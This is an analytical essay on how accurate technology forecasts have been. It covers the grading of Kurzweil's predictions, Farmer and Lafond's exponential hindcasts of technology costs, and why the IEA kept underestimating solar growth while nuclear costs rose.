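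In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade 172 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers who worked directly with Armstrong judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. If we leave out undecided cases, as Arb did, Kurzweil scores 48% with the first group and 34% with the second. The higher score is close to Asimov's and Clarke's, but Asimov and Clarke were predicting at least three times as far ahead.

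The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that Armstrong divided them into 105 statements, which 34 people graded. They judged 52% fully false and 12% fully true. Including the weaker verdicts, false judgments outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The longer lead time may explain some of the decline, and the later predictions may also have been bolder.

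The lowest score, 7%, came from an engineer who checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions after a magazine article cited the list alongside the 86% figure.

These scores differ partly because they cover different sets of predictions. Kurzweil chose his own list, Armstrong worked through a book chapter, and Wikipedia's editors probably picked predictions that readers would find striking.

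Splitting a compound claim can also change the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that most local roads would not change. Splitting can also lower his score when several claims depend on one that fails.

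How strictly predictions are graded matters at least as much. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten random predictions and found half of them at least partly true. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, gave the same ten only 10–20%. Kurzweil is far more lenient. In 2005, he said computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* explains that he meant they would be built into clothing and surroundings, and that he would consider himself technically correct.

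All these percentages of correct predictions also fail to measure forecast bias. A prediction that a device will be common by 2019 is true whether the device became common in 2018 or in 2005, so a list of such predictions can reveal forecasts that expected change too early but can hardly reveal those that expected it too late.

### Computing power and life expectancy

Forecasts of quantities are a better test of the trend. Kurzweil expected personal computers to match a human brain, at 20,000 trillion calculations a second, by around 2020. The critical blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) puts actual computing power in 2019 at about a thousandth of the forecast. That would be about 20 trillion calculations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest consumer graphics cards that year.

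Kurzweil's fitted curve implies that $1,000 bought about 1.4 billion calculations a second in 1999, and that this number was growing by 76% a year. We can use these figures to work out what different rules would have predicted.

| Rule | Forecast for 2019 (calculations a second) | Compared with 20 trillion | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 14 billion | about 1,500 times too low | −7.3 |
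| Exponential extrapolation at 76% a year | 115 trillion | about 6 times too high | +1.8 |
| Kurzweil's fitted, accelerating curve | 550 trillion | about 27 times too high | +3.3 |
| Kurzweil's forecast of a brain-level computer by about 2020 | 20,000 trillion | about 1,000 times too high | +6.9 |

Exponential extrapolation is easily the most accurate. Adding acceleration makes the forecast worse, but the fitted curve is still far better than the straight line. Kurzweil's actual forecast was higher than his curve, perhaps because he expected computers to switch to a less demanding kind of calculation suited to neural networks. The comparison is rough, since it depends on what counts as a calculation and as a personal computer. But exponential extrapolation would still come closest if the 2019 figure were off by a factor of four in either direction.

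The engineer who scored Kurzweil at 7% thinks the slowdown was foreseeable. Chipmakers had been racing to beat an industry roadmap, which for a while made progress look faster than exponential. People in the field expected this burst to end. They also expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, a problem covered even in undergraduate courses. Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve and didn't take this into account.

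Life expectancy, by contrast, was never growing exponentially. From 1950 onward, it rose in roughly a straight line, and its growth then tended to slow. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that the gain would exceed a full year within ten years. The engineer found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing causes of unusually early death, which can't continue at the same rate once those causes are rare.

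Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* gives the actual figure for the United States as 78.9. Life expectancy was about 77 in 1999, so adding 0.2 years annually would have given 81, about two years too high. Kurzweil's forecast was more than 20 years too high. Plotting the series on linear and logarithmic scales would have shown no sign of the acceleration he assumed, although it would not have made the choice between linear and exponential growth obvious, because a rise of a few percent looks almost straight on both scales.

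Computing and life expectancy are only two series, and critics picked them after the outcomes were known, so we can't use them to judge how often exponential extrapolation works. That requires systematic tests, like those on the costs of many technologies.

### From what is possible to what people do

Most of the graded predictions described daily life rather than a quantity, so even a perfect forecast of computing power could have led to a wrong prediction. In *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*, Armstrong published the average grade and the amount of disagreement for each of the 105 statements about 2019, so readers can see which ones failed.

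The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike projection, and they judged all five false. The predictions were that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that people could be fooled about whether someone was physically present. A convincing artificial sense of touch would also be widely available, people would use it for medical examinations and sex, and many would prefer it even when a partner was nearby. These predictions are so closely related that they nearly amount to a single failure. Cheaper computing helps with virtual reality, but it doesn't produce comfortable displays, convincing touch or demand for either.

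The two most accurate statements were that a human underclass would still be an issue, and that privacy would remain a major concern despite near-unbreakable encryption. They averaged 1.3 and 1.4 on the scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Both largely predict that an existing problem would persist, and neither depends on faster-than-exponential growth.

Online meetings are an example of a technology that arrived without the predicted change in behavior. Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019. By then the technology had been good enough for years, but most people preferred to meet in person. Both predictions came true in 2020, but only because of the pandemic.

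Arb's figures fit this pattern. Of the three science fiction writers' combined predictions, 51% of those about what technology could do came true, compared with 35% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. All three writers did worse on the second kind. We would expect this if predicting social effects as well as the technology adds another chance to be wrong, though the two kinds of prediction may also differ in other ways.

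Kurzweil's forecasts weren't always most accurate for the technologies most directly linked to his trend. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was much better on software. For example, he predicted wide use of neural networks when many people would have dismissed the idea. He also predicted that carbon nanotubes would be common in computer chips, but silicon still dominated. A single correction for all technology would have adjusted both predictions in the same way.

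### Better than chance, but overconfident

Armstrong defends Kurzweil's 30% success rate as much better than chance, because the predictions weren't yes-or-no questions with even odds. He calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at judging his own accuracy.

This seems fair, because most detailed claims someone could invent about the future would be false. In 1999, it was far from obvious that people would have almost every move stored in a database somewhere. But nobody knows how often such predictions would come true by chance. A forecaster can raise the success rate by adding predictions that are nearly certain. Predictions that share an assumption also tend to succeed or fail together, so the 172 predictions provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

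L. Sprague de Camp, whose review of older science fiction appeared just before Heinlein's essay in Galaxy Science Fiction, thought futurists' success rate was barely better than luck. He thought it seemed higher because people remember the hits and forget the wild guesses. Grading every prediction in a book avoids this selective memory, but it doesn't show how many would have come true by chance.

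An exponential correction may contribute nothing to a forecaster's accuracy, even if the forecasts beat chance by a wide margin. Kurzweil knew a great deal about computers, and his predictions might have been better if he had assumed less acceleration. Testing the rule would require two sets of forecasts from similarly knowledgeable people, one made with the correction and one without.

The engineer's review of other futurists comes closest to this, though not very close. The physicist Michio Kaku and the futurist Patrick Dixon, who both relied on exponential progress, had success rates of 3% and 10%. The programmer Steve Yegge, who relied on detailed knowledge of the industry, had a rate of 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan had a rate of 100%, mostly because he made conservative predictions and bet against bad ones. But the engineer chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, partly because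 they had been accurate, and Caplan's perfect score mainly shows that forecasters can raise their success rates by being cautious.

Calibration is a separate problem. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* contains some of the best-known forecasts in professional futurism. According to Karnofsky, a 2002 review judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90–95% confident, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks being right 40–50% of the time on interesting questions is still useful.

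### Predictions that came true late

If a forecaster is right about what will happen but wrong about when, the forecasts may only need later dates. Some people have suggested that most of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 had come true by 2019. This could mean that his predictions come true ten years late, or that they take twice as long as he expects. His 1999 predictions for 2019 can help tell these apart, because they would come true by 2029 in the first case and by 2039 in the second.

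Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the human brain's computing speed by 2010, and they did in about 2012. In 2005, he predicted that people would be interacting with virtual personalities by 2010, but this became common only with the chatbots of the 2020s. He predicted translation apps for conversation and glasses that caption speech for 2019, and they arrived only shortly before then. He was slightly too cautious about chess, predicting in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998, a year later than it happened.

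However, a test that counts predictions as correct even if they come true late is easy to pass. Most of Kurzweil's predictions will stay true once they become true, so his score should rise as long as technology advances. The score of a forecaster who had no idea about timing would rise in the same way.

Some of Kurzweil's largest claims are still open. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with it. Karnofsky thinks that if advanced AI makes this the most important century, Kurzweil will look prescient but a little early. The 2045 claim depends on acceleration much more than the 2029 claim does. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, acceleration after 2000 makes computing power about 30 times higher in 2029 than it would be with a constant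 doubling time, and about 5,600 times higher in 2045.

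## Testing exponential extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies

To find out how often exponential extrapolation works, a researcher has to apply one fixed rule to many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and beer. They made hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date, so researchers can check them against later costs.

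### One rule for every technology

The rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which the inflation-adjusted cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond take the logarithm of the cost and assume that

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper) and the noise is a random shock that differs from year to year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. In this model shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year and the estimate of μ stays the same, the forecasts for all later years rise by 20% too.

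In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had instead fitted a straight line through all the past log costs, which assumes that costs return to the line after a shock. Solar power had recently become more expensive, so their forecast for it began with a sharp drop back to the line in the first year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk, which starts from the latest cost, was more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

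The estimate of μ is the average of the last five yearly changes. The costs in between cancel out, so only the first and last of the six costs matter. If a product's cost fell from $100 to $60 over five years, the forecast is $36 after another five years and $21.60 after ten, because the rule multiplies the cost by 0.6 every five years. Five changes are very few, but a short window left more years to forecast.

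### Where the 6,391 forecasts come from

Farmer and Lafond made a forecast from every possible starting year to every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead. A series of 13 yearly costs gives 28 forecasts: seven from the sixth year, six from the seventh, and so on. All the series together give 6,391 forecasts.

A few long series supply much of this total. The series for milk in the United States covers 79 years and, by the same counting rule, supplies 1,270 forecasts, about a fifth of them all. Milk, aluminum, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules together supply more than half. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally makes little difference to the results. But milk and aluminum improved by only about 2% a year, and at that rate 20 years of linear growth falls just 6% short of exponential growth. Forecasts for such series are therefore a weak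 test of whether a forecaster should compound past rates, although they do test whether those rates persist.

For lead times of up to 11 years, Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant forecast bias, even at the lenient 10% level. At longer lead times, costs tended to be slightly higher than the rule predicted.

The long-range result rests on much less data. Only 20 of the 53 series are long enough for a 12-year forecast, and only nine for a 20-year one. Milk accounts for 54 of the 121 forecasts made 20 years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlap, so a slump in one industry can make dozens of them inaccurate. The slowdown could be a general tendency or just the history of a few products. The shorter-range result is more reliable, though a small bias in either direction could have gone undetected.

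### Why the range widens so quickly

Farmer and Lafond derive the typical size of the errors from two sources. The first is the shocks still to come. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K (the yearly noise), then over a lead time of τ years their variances add up to K²τ. The second is the forecaster's estimate of the drift. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies this by τ². Together they give

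variance of the log error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The table shows the square root of this, the standard deviation of the log error, as a multiple of the yearly noise.

| Lead time | Drift estimated from 5 changes | Drift estimated from 33 changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 years | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

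When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical forecast error is 1.1 times the yearly noise after one year and 5.5 times after ten. Two thirds of the ten-year error variance comes from error in the drift estimate. More data would reduce that part, but even if the drift were known exactly, the typical ten-year error would be 3.2 times the yearly noise.

The formula also treats K as known. If a forecaster estimates K from the same five changes, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is twice what the formula gives. The squared errors in the hindcasts were about double this adjusted figure.

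Farmer and Lafond attribute the remaining gap to autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good or bad year for a technology tends to precede another of the same kind. They added a parameter, θ, for the strength of this effect and found that a value of 0.63 matched the observed errors well at almost all lead times from one to 20 years. For long lead times and long data series, this adjustment widens the forecast range by nearly 40%.

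The ranges therefore look well calibrated, but partly because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make them so. The average of the θ values estimated from individual series was only 0.25, too low to explain the size of the observed errors. But they used the same θ for all 20 lead times, so the fitting alone doesn't explain the close match.

### A ten-year range for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules are enough to calculate a price forecast from 2013 to 2023. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over 33 yearly changes, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, a price drop of about 10%, with yearly noise of 0.15.

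The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30 per watt in 2013 dollars. For a ten-year forecast based on 33 changes, the table gives a multiple of 3.6, which autocorrelation raises to 4.85. Multiplying 4.85 by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.73 for the log error. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, a factor of 3.3, so it runs from $0.09 to $1.00 per watt.

That is a wide range for a product with 34 years of price data and one of the best-known cost trends in the world. The forecast implies about an 8% chance that modules would cost more in 2023 than in 2013. Without autocorrelation, the range would have been $0.12 to $0.74.

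Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the exercise with a longer solar series, in which prices fell somewhat faster, and with θ at 0.23. Their 90% range for the price ten years ahead is 10% to 85% of the starting price, while Farmer and Lafond's is 11% to 122%. Only the second range includes a price increase, although both came from the same research group using nearly the same method. The wider range seems safer, because Farmer and Lafond had found that a θ of 0.25 was too low to explain past errors.

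Exponential extrapolation also has an advantage unrelated to optimism, which is that its forecasts don't depend on whether progress is measured in dollars per watt or watts per dollar. In the solar example, if the price fell smoothly by 10% a year to $0.82, a linear forecast that keeps subtracting the last yearly drop would make modules free in less than ten years. A linear forecast of watts per dollar, the reciprocal of the price, gives a price of $0.42 in ten years. Exponential extrapolation gives $0.30 with either measure.

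### Faster technologies are less predictable

Across the 53 technologies, the ones that improved faster also had more yearly noise. Farmer and Lafond fit the relationship with a straight line,

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement in the logarithm of cost,

which accounts for 87% of the variation in noise. They had no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

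The next table applies this line to three imaginary technologies. It shows how many times cheaper each becomes in ten years, with the drift estimated from 16 yearly changes and θ set at 0.63. The linear forecast assumes that the amount a dollar buys rises each year by as much as it did in the most recent year.

| Yearly improvement in log cost | Yearly noise | Exponential forecast | 90% range | Linear forecast |
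|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (like milk) | 0.035 | 1.2 times cheaper | 0.9 to 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 (like solar modules) | 0.10 | 2.7 times cheaper | 1.2 to 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 (like transistors) | 0.40 | 148 times cheaper | 4 to 5,200 | 4.9 |

For a technology like milk, the choice between linear and exponential extrapolation makes no practical difference. The choice matters for a technology like solar modules, but a ten-year outcome could easily land closer to the linear forecast by chance. For a technology like transistors, the linear forecast is near the bottom of the range and would almost always be much too low.

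So exponential extrapolation is most valuable where its own forecasts are least certain. A forecaster who corrects a linear guess of 4.9 to 148 has probably removed a large bias, but the 148 could still be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. These figures are rough because individual technologies differ from the line. For example, transistors had yearly noise of only 0.24, while DNA sequencing, which improved fastest, had 0.83.

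### The technologies left out of the test

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies. They wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they removed 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, which left 53. The 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn, gas pipelines, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity.

Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs improved significantly over the whole series, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict. This selection can exclude large forecasting errors. Suppose a product's cost falls for ten years and then climbs back over the next ten. A forecaster in the tenth year would have extended the fall and been badly wrong, but the test would leave the product out because its cost shows no significant improvement over all 20 years. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they reran the test on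 random halves of the 53 technologies, but that doesn't show how including the other 13 would have changed the results.

Including all the excluded series wouldn't necessarily make the rule look overoptimistic, because it extends cost increases as readily as decreases. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a trend, so forecasts that are too low and too high should roughly balance. The cost of nuclear electricity mostly rose, so the rule would often have predicted further rises. Experts' forecasts for the United States, by contrast, were too low by about a factor of three for decades. The rule would do worst on technologies that improved for a while and then stopped.

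The way the data were collected is a second source of selection. Most of the series come from a database that Nagy and others built from what they could find in articles, government reports and market research. Lafond and colleagues warn that it probably has a strong sample bias, because its series are examples from the literature on falling costs. Researchers have less reason to publish a cost curve for a product that never got cheaper.

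The sample is also mostly chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies, while only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they stop just before the oil shocks of the 1970s drove up the price of the chemical industry's main raw material. With a few more years of data, some steady declines might have reversed.

Unlike the selection problem, some flaws in the data make the forecasts look less accurate. Television sets improved greatly in quality, for instance, but the series records only their cost. Farmer and Lafond expect better measurements to make the forecasts more accurate. Cleaner data on the same products might reduce the errors, but it wouldn't remove the selection problem.

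### Does progress follow time or production?

Under Moore's law, costs depend on time. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed in 1936 that they depend on experience instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the cost of solar modules falls 23% per doubling.

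Nagy and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind but slightly worse at long lead times. A law that uses only annual production, and so reflects economies of scale rather than accumulated experience, did worse at short lead times. The economist William Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the statistical comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits accidents in past data as well as the trend.

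Even so, errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one law to another.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform so similarly because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if production grows at a steady percentage rate and costs follow Wright's law, then costs also fall at a steady percentage rate, as in Moore's law. Adding up production over time also smooths out good and bad years, so the data contain few periods in which the two laws' predictions differ clearly.

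Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if the growth rate of production changed. In Lafond and colleagues' solar data, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. If that continues for another ten years, both laws put the price at about 30% of its starting level. If the growth rate halves, Moore's law still gives 30%, but Wright's law gives 55%. If the growth rate instead rises by half, Wright's law gives 16%. Wright's law can therefore justify a forecast of faster progress only if there are grounds to expect production to speed up.

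Wright's law is harder to use in practice than these tests suggest, because both teams scored it using actual future production figures, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, it was only slightly better than Moore's law on the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues tested. An earlier study by Alberth had found it vastly superior, but that study measured forecast horizons in doublings of production rather than years. It is also unclear how much of the relationship is causal, because falling prices can raise production as well as the reverse.

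Extrapolating exponential growth is riskier for production than for costs. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extend the trend in solar energy, which had grown by 42.5% a year for 30 years and reached 0.22% of the world's energy consumption. On that trend, solar would supply 20% by 2027, but with about a year to go, its share is still far lower. They offered the figure only as an illustration, and said that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth.

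*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, forecasts the spread of technologies with curves that level off. Its 90% range for solar power in 2050 is 18 to 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, a factor of 16.

Farmer, Lafond or both co-authored all these cost studies, which share most of their data. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) brings together a decade of the group's work on such curves. The agreement among the papers shows that the results don't depend much on the statistical method, but it is weaker evidence that the results would hold for a different set of technologies.

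### Measured rates without extra acceleration

These tests support a modest kind of exponential correction, in which the forecaster extends a technology's past percentage rate of improvement and puts a wide range around the result. They don't support assuming that the rate itself will rise. If rates typically rose, progress over ten years would usually outrun a forecast based on the previous five. Farmer and Lafond found no sign of this, and beyond 11 years progress fell slightly behind the forecasts.

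Their experiments with longer windows also suggest that rates of improvement did not keep rising. Errors shrank as the window grew from four yearly changes to 16, by roughly the amount expected if each technology's rate were constant. If rates had kept rising, forecasts based on only the latest few changes would have been the most accurate. A forecaster who sees two or three exceptionally fast years should therefore be slow to treat them as a new trend. This may not apply to AI test scores, where Todd did better after giving the recent, faster trend more weight.

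An unjustified acceleration can also go unnoticed for a long time. A forecaster in 2013 who assumed that solar prices would fall one and a half times as fast as before would have predicted $0.18 per watt for 2023 instead of $0.30. If the old rate is right, such forecasts are about 40% too low on average. But $0.18 is well inside the 90% range of $0.09 to $1.00, so it would take a large set of forecasts to show which rule is better.

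Information technology is the strongest case for assuming acceleration. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that it has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and conclude that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over short ones. Farmer and Lafond put the limit for such short periods at about 50 years. Most technology forecasts cover much less time than that. Even for computing, Kurzweil's accelerating curve overshot the actual 2019 value by more than a constant growth rate would have.

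## Solar and nuclear power: forecasts that erred in opposite directions

Solar and nuclear power came into use at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the Vanguard I satellite carried solar cells into orbit two years later. Farmer and Lafond report that by 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had generally doubled or tripled. Official forecasters greatly underestimated solar power and greatly overestimated nuclear power. A rule that raised every forecast would have improved the solar forecasts but made the nuclear ones even worse.

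### Solar outlooks that kept installations flat

In 2000, according to Energy Bulletin, the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted that the world would have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by 2020. A gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor. By 2010 the world was installing about 18 GW in a single year, and by 2020 it had more than 700 GW in total. Capacity in 2000 was little more than 1 GW, so the IEA's prediction implied growth of about 15% a year, while the actual rate was nearly 40%.

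Later outlooks repeated the error. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* describes a comparison by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher in Eindhoven, who found that the IEA had underestimated solar growth every year since 2002. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy analyst Koomey, notes that in Hoekstra's graph the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at that level. Under that assumption, total capacity grows linearly.

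*Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?*, a review of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, pv magazine reports. The large underestimates were in renewable electricity, especially solar.

The IEA's recent outlooks still show annual solar installations staying nearly flat. Its medium-term report of October 2025 predicted almost 600 GW of new solar capacity that year and a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) puts the actual figure for 2025 about 10% higher, although the two organizations may count capacity differently. The *World Energy Outlook* from the same autumn has two scenarios, in which installations average 540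 and 650 GW a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026), published in November, reports that the newest medium-term forecast is 3,600 GW from 2026 to 2031, or 600 GW a year if it covers six full years.

### Scenarios that depend on policy

The IEA usually replies to critics that its long-term scenarios are not forecasts. Each scenario works out what would happen under a stated set of government policies. A scenario that assumes current policies can therefore turn out too low simply because governments later did more to support solar power. World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* describes how readers can compare scenarios to see what further measures a target such as net zero emissions by 2050 would require.

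This defense is reasonable for some old outlooks but weaker for cost projections. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) treat projections as forecasts that depend on a scenario. They examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a 23% fall, while the actual fall was about 80%, so the projected 2020 cost was almost four times the true cost. Way and colleagues also plotted cost projections by the IEA and others from the most ambitious climate scenarios, and even these were too high.

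One reason was that many modelers assumed costs would never fall below certain levels, called "floor costs". Solar costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues know of no good evidence for these floors, and they also criticize the modelers' seemingly arbitrary limits on how quickly renewables could grow.

Companies that sell forecasts also underestimated solar growth, although they have good reason to allow for likely changes in policy. In 2019, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly solar installations to reach at most 120–125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Installations in 2024 reached 602 GW, according to REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025). BloombergNEF predicted 124–157 GW for 2021 and later raised this to 160–209 GW. The policy defense also doesn't apply to the IEA's medium-term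 reports, which present their figures as forecasts.

### Exponential extrapolation of solar installations

To check whether exponential extrapolation would have done better, the table compares three simple rules for forecasting solar installations. The exponential rule assumes that installations will grow by the same factor over the next five years as over the last five. The second rule keeps installations constant, as the IEA tended to do, and the third adds the same increase as in the previous five years. The world installed about 0.3 GW in 2000, 1.4 GW in 2005, 18 GW in 2010, 50 GW in 2015 and 135 GW in 2020. All figures in the table are in gigawatts a year.

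| Forecast | Constant installations | Linear growth in installations | Exponential growth in installations | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2005 for 2010 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 18 |
| Made in 2010 for 2015 | 18 | 35 | 231 | 50 |
| Made in 2015 for 2020 | 50 | 82 | 139 | 135 |
| Made in 2020 for 2025 | 135 | 220 | 365 | 664 |

Exponential extrapolation comes closest in three of the four cases, but its forecast for 2015 is more than four times too high. Installations had grown thirteenfold between 2005 and 2010, helped by generous subsidies in Germany and a few other countries, but grew much more slowly over the next five years.

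The constant-installations rule has an average log error of −1.54, and the linear-growth rule has −0.99. The exponential-growth rule averages almost exactly zero, so it shows no forecast bias in this sample. It still isn't very accurate. Its log errors average 0.79 in size, so a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 2.2. Four forecasts are also very few, and a different choice of years would change the results.

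The same rule looks much less accurate when applied from 2025. It predicts that the world will install about 3,300 GW in 2030, while SolarPower Europe, an industry association with no obvious reason to underestimate growth, expects 864 GW. Growth in yearly installations fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). For 2026, SolarPower Europe expects an 8% decline to 612 GW, the first decline in over 20 years. The main cause is a policy change in China, which installed 57% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. In a growing number of countries, solar farms also face congested grids and low or negative electricity prices when the sun shines.

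The IEA's flat-line forecast was badly wrong for two decades but may now be the better one. A forecaster who learned from the old errors to always raise solar forecasts would be doing so at a bad time. Fitting a ceiling to solar growth is one way to allow for a slowdown, but it requires estimating the ceiling.

### Experts, models and the cost of energy

Exponential extrapolation underestimated how far solar costs would fall in the 2010s. Way and colleagues estimate that the costs of solar, wind and batteries have fallen by roughly 10% a year over the long run. Extending this rate from 2010 would have overestimated the 2020 cost of solar by a factor of about 1.8, though it would have been much closer than the average model projection.

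In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether this was a wider problem. They compared ranges of likely costs from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists to state how uncertain they are about a future cost, with ranges from four statistical models that extend past trends using either Moore's law or Wright's law. They checked forecasts starting from various years before 2019 against costs in 2019. Six energy technologies had enough data for both methods, and the longest lead time was ten years.

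The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from CMCC, an Italian climate research center. But both methods' central forecasts were too high for five of the six. Even models that assumed costs would keep falling at their past percentage rate underestimated how far costs would fall.

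Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. They warn that the technologies are correlated and that the test covers one particular period. Even if the six outcomes were independent, an unbiased method would produce at least five forecasts that were too high about 11% of the time. The same policies affected several of the technologies, so the evidence for a general bias is weaker still.

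The explanation also affects how a forecaster should correct the error. If policy made costs fall faster, a forecaster who expects stronger policy has reason to predict faster progress. Someone who assumes that all technologies accelerate would make the same adjustment even where governments were withdrawing support.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind costs also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. Experts surveyed again in 2020 forecast costs for 2050 that were 50% lower than the earlier forecasts. Yet the new forecasts implied that costs would fall by only about 1.5% to 2.2% a year over the next three decades. The experts had lowered their starting point, as the IEA had raised its own for solar, but they still expected costs to fall slowly from there.

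### Making experts less certain

The experts in Meng and colleagues' comparison were overconfident as well as too pessimistic about progress. Their ranges for ten technologies in 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'.

One proposed remedy is to have technical specialists take turns with experts on policy and technology adoption over several rounds of forecasting. Engineers know a technology well but may give little thought to the laws, markets and public attitudes that will affect its use. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

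This is promising because those factors contributed heavily to the errors in both solar and nuclear forecasts. But the pilot showed only that the ranges widened, not that they were better calibrated. Unlike an exponential correction, the briefings also had no fixed direction, and could lead one forecaster to allow for generous subsidies and another to allow for a ban.

### Solar costs since the 2021 forecasts

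Way and colleagues forecast costs with Wright's law, using the random-walk method to set the width of the ranges. Their central forecasts for solar power, batteries and hydrogen equipment were well below the most optimistic projections they found elsewhere. For nuclear power, past costs were flat or rising, so the same approach gave no reason to expect large savings.

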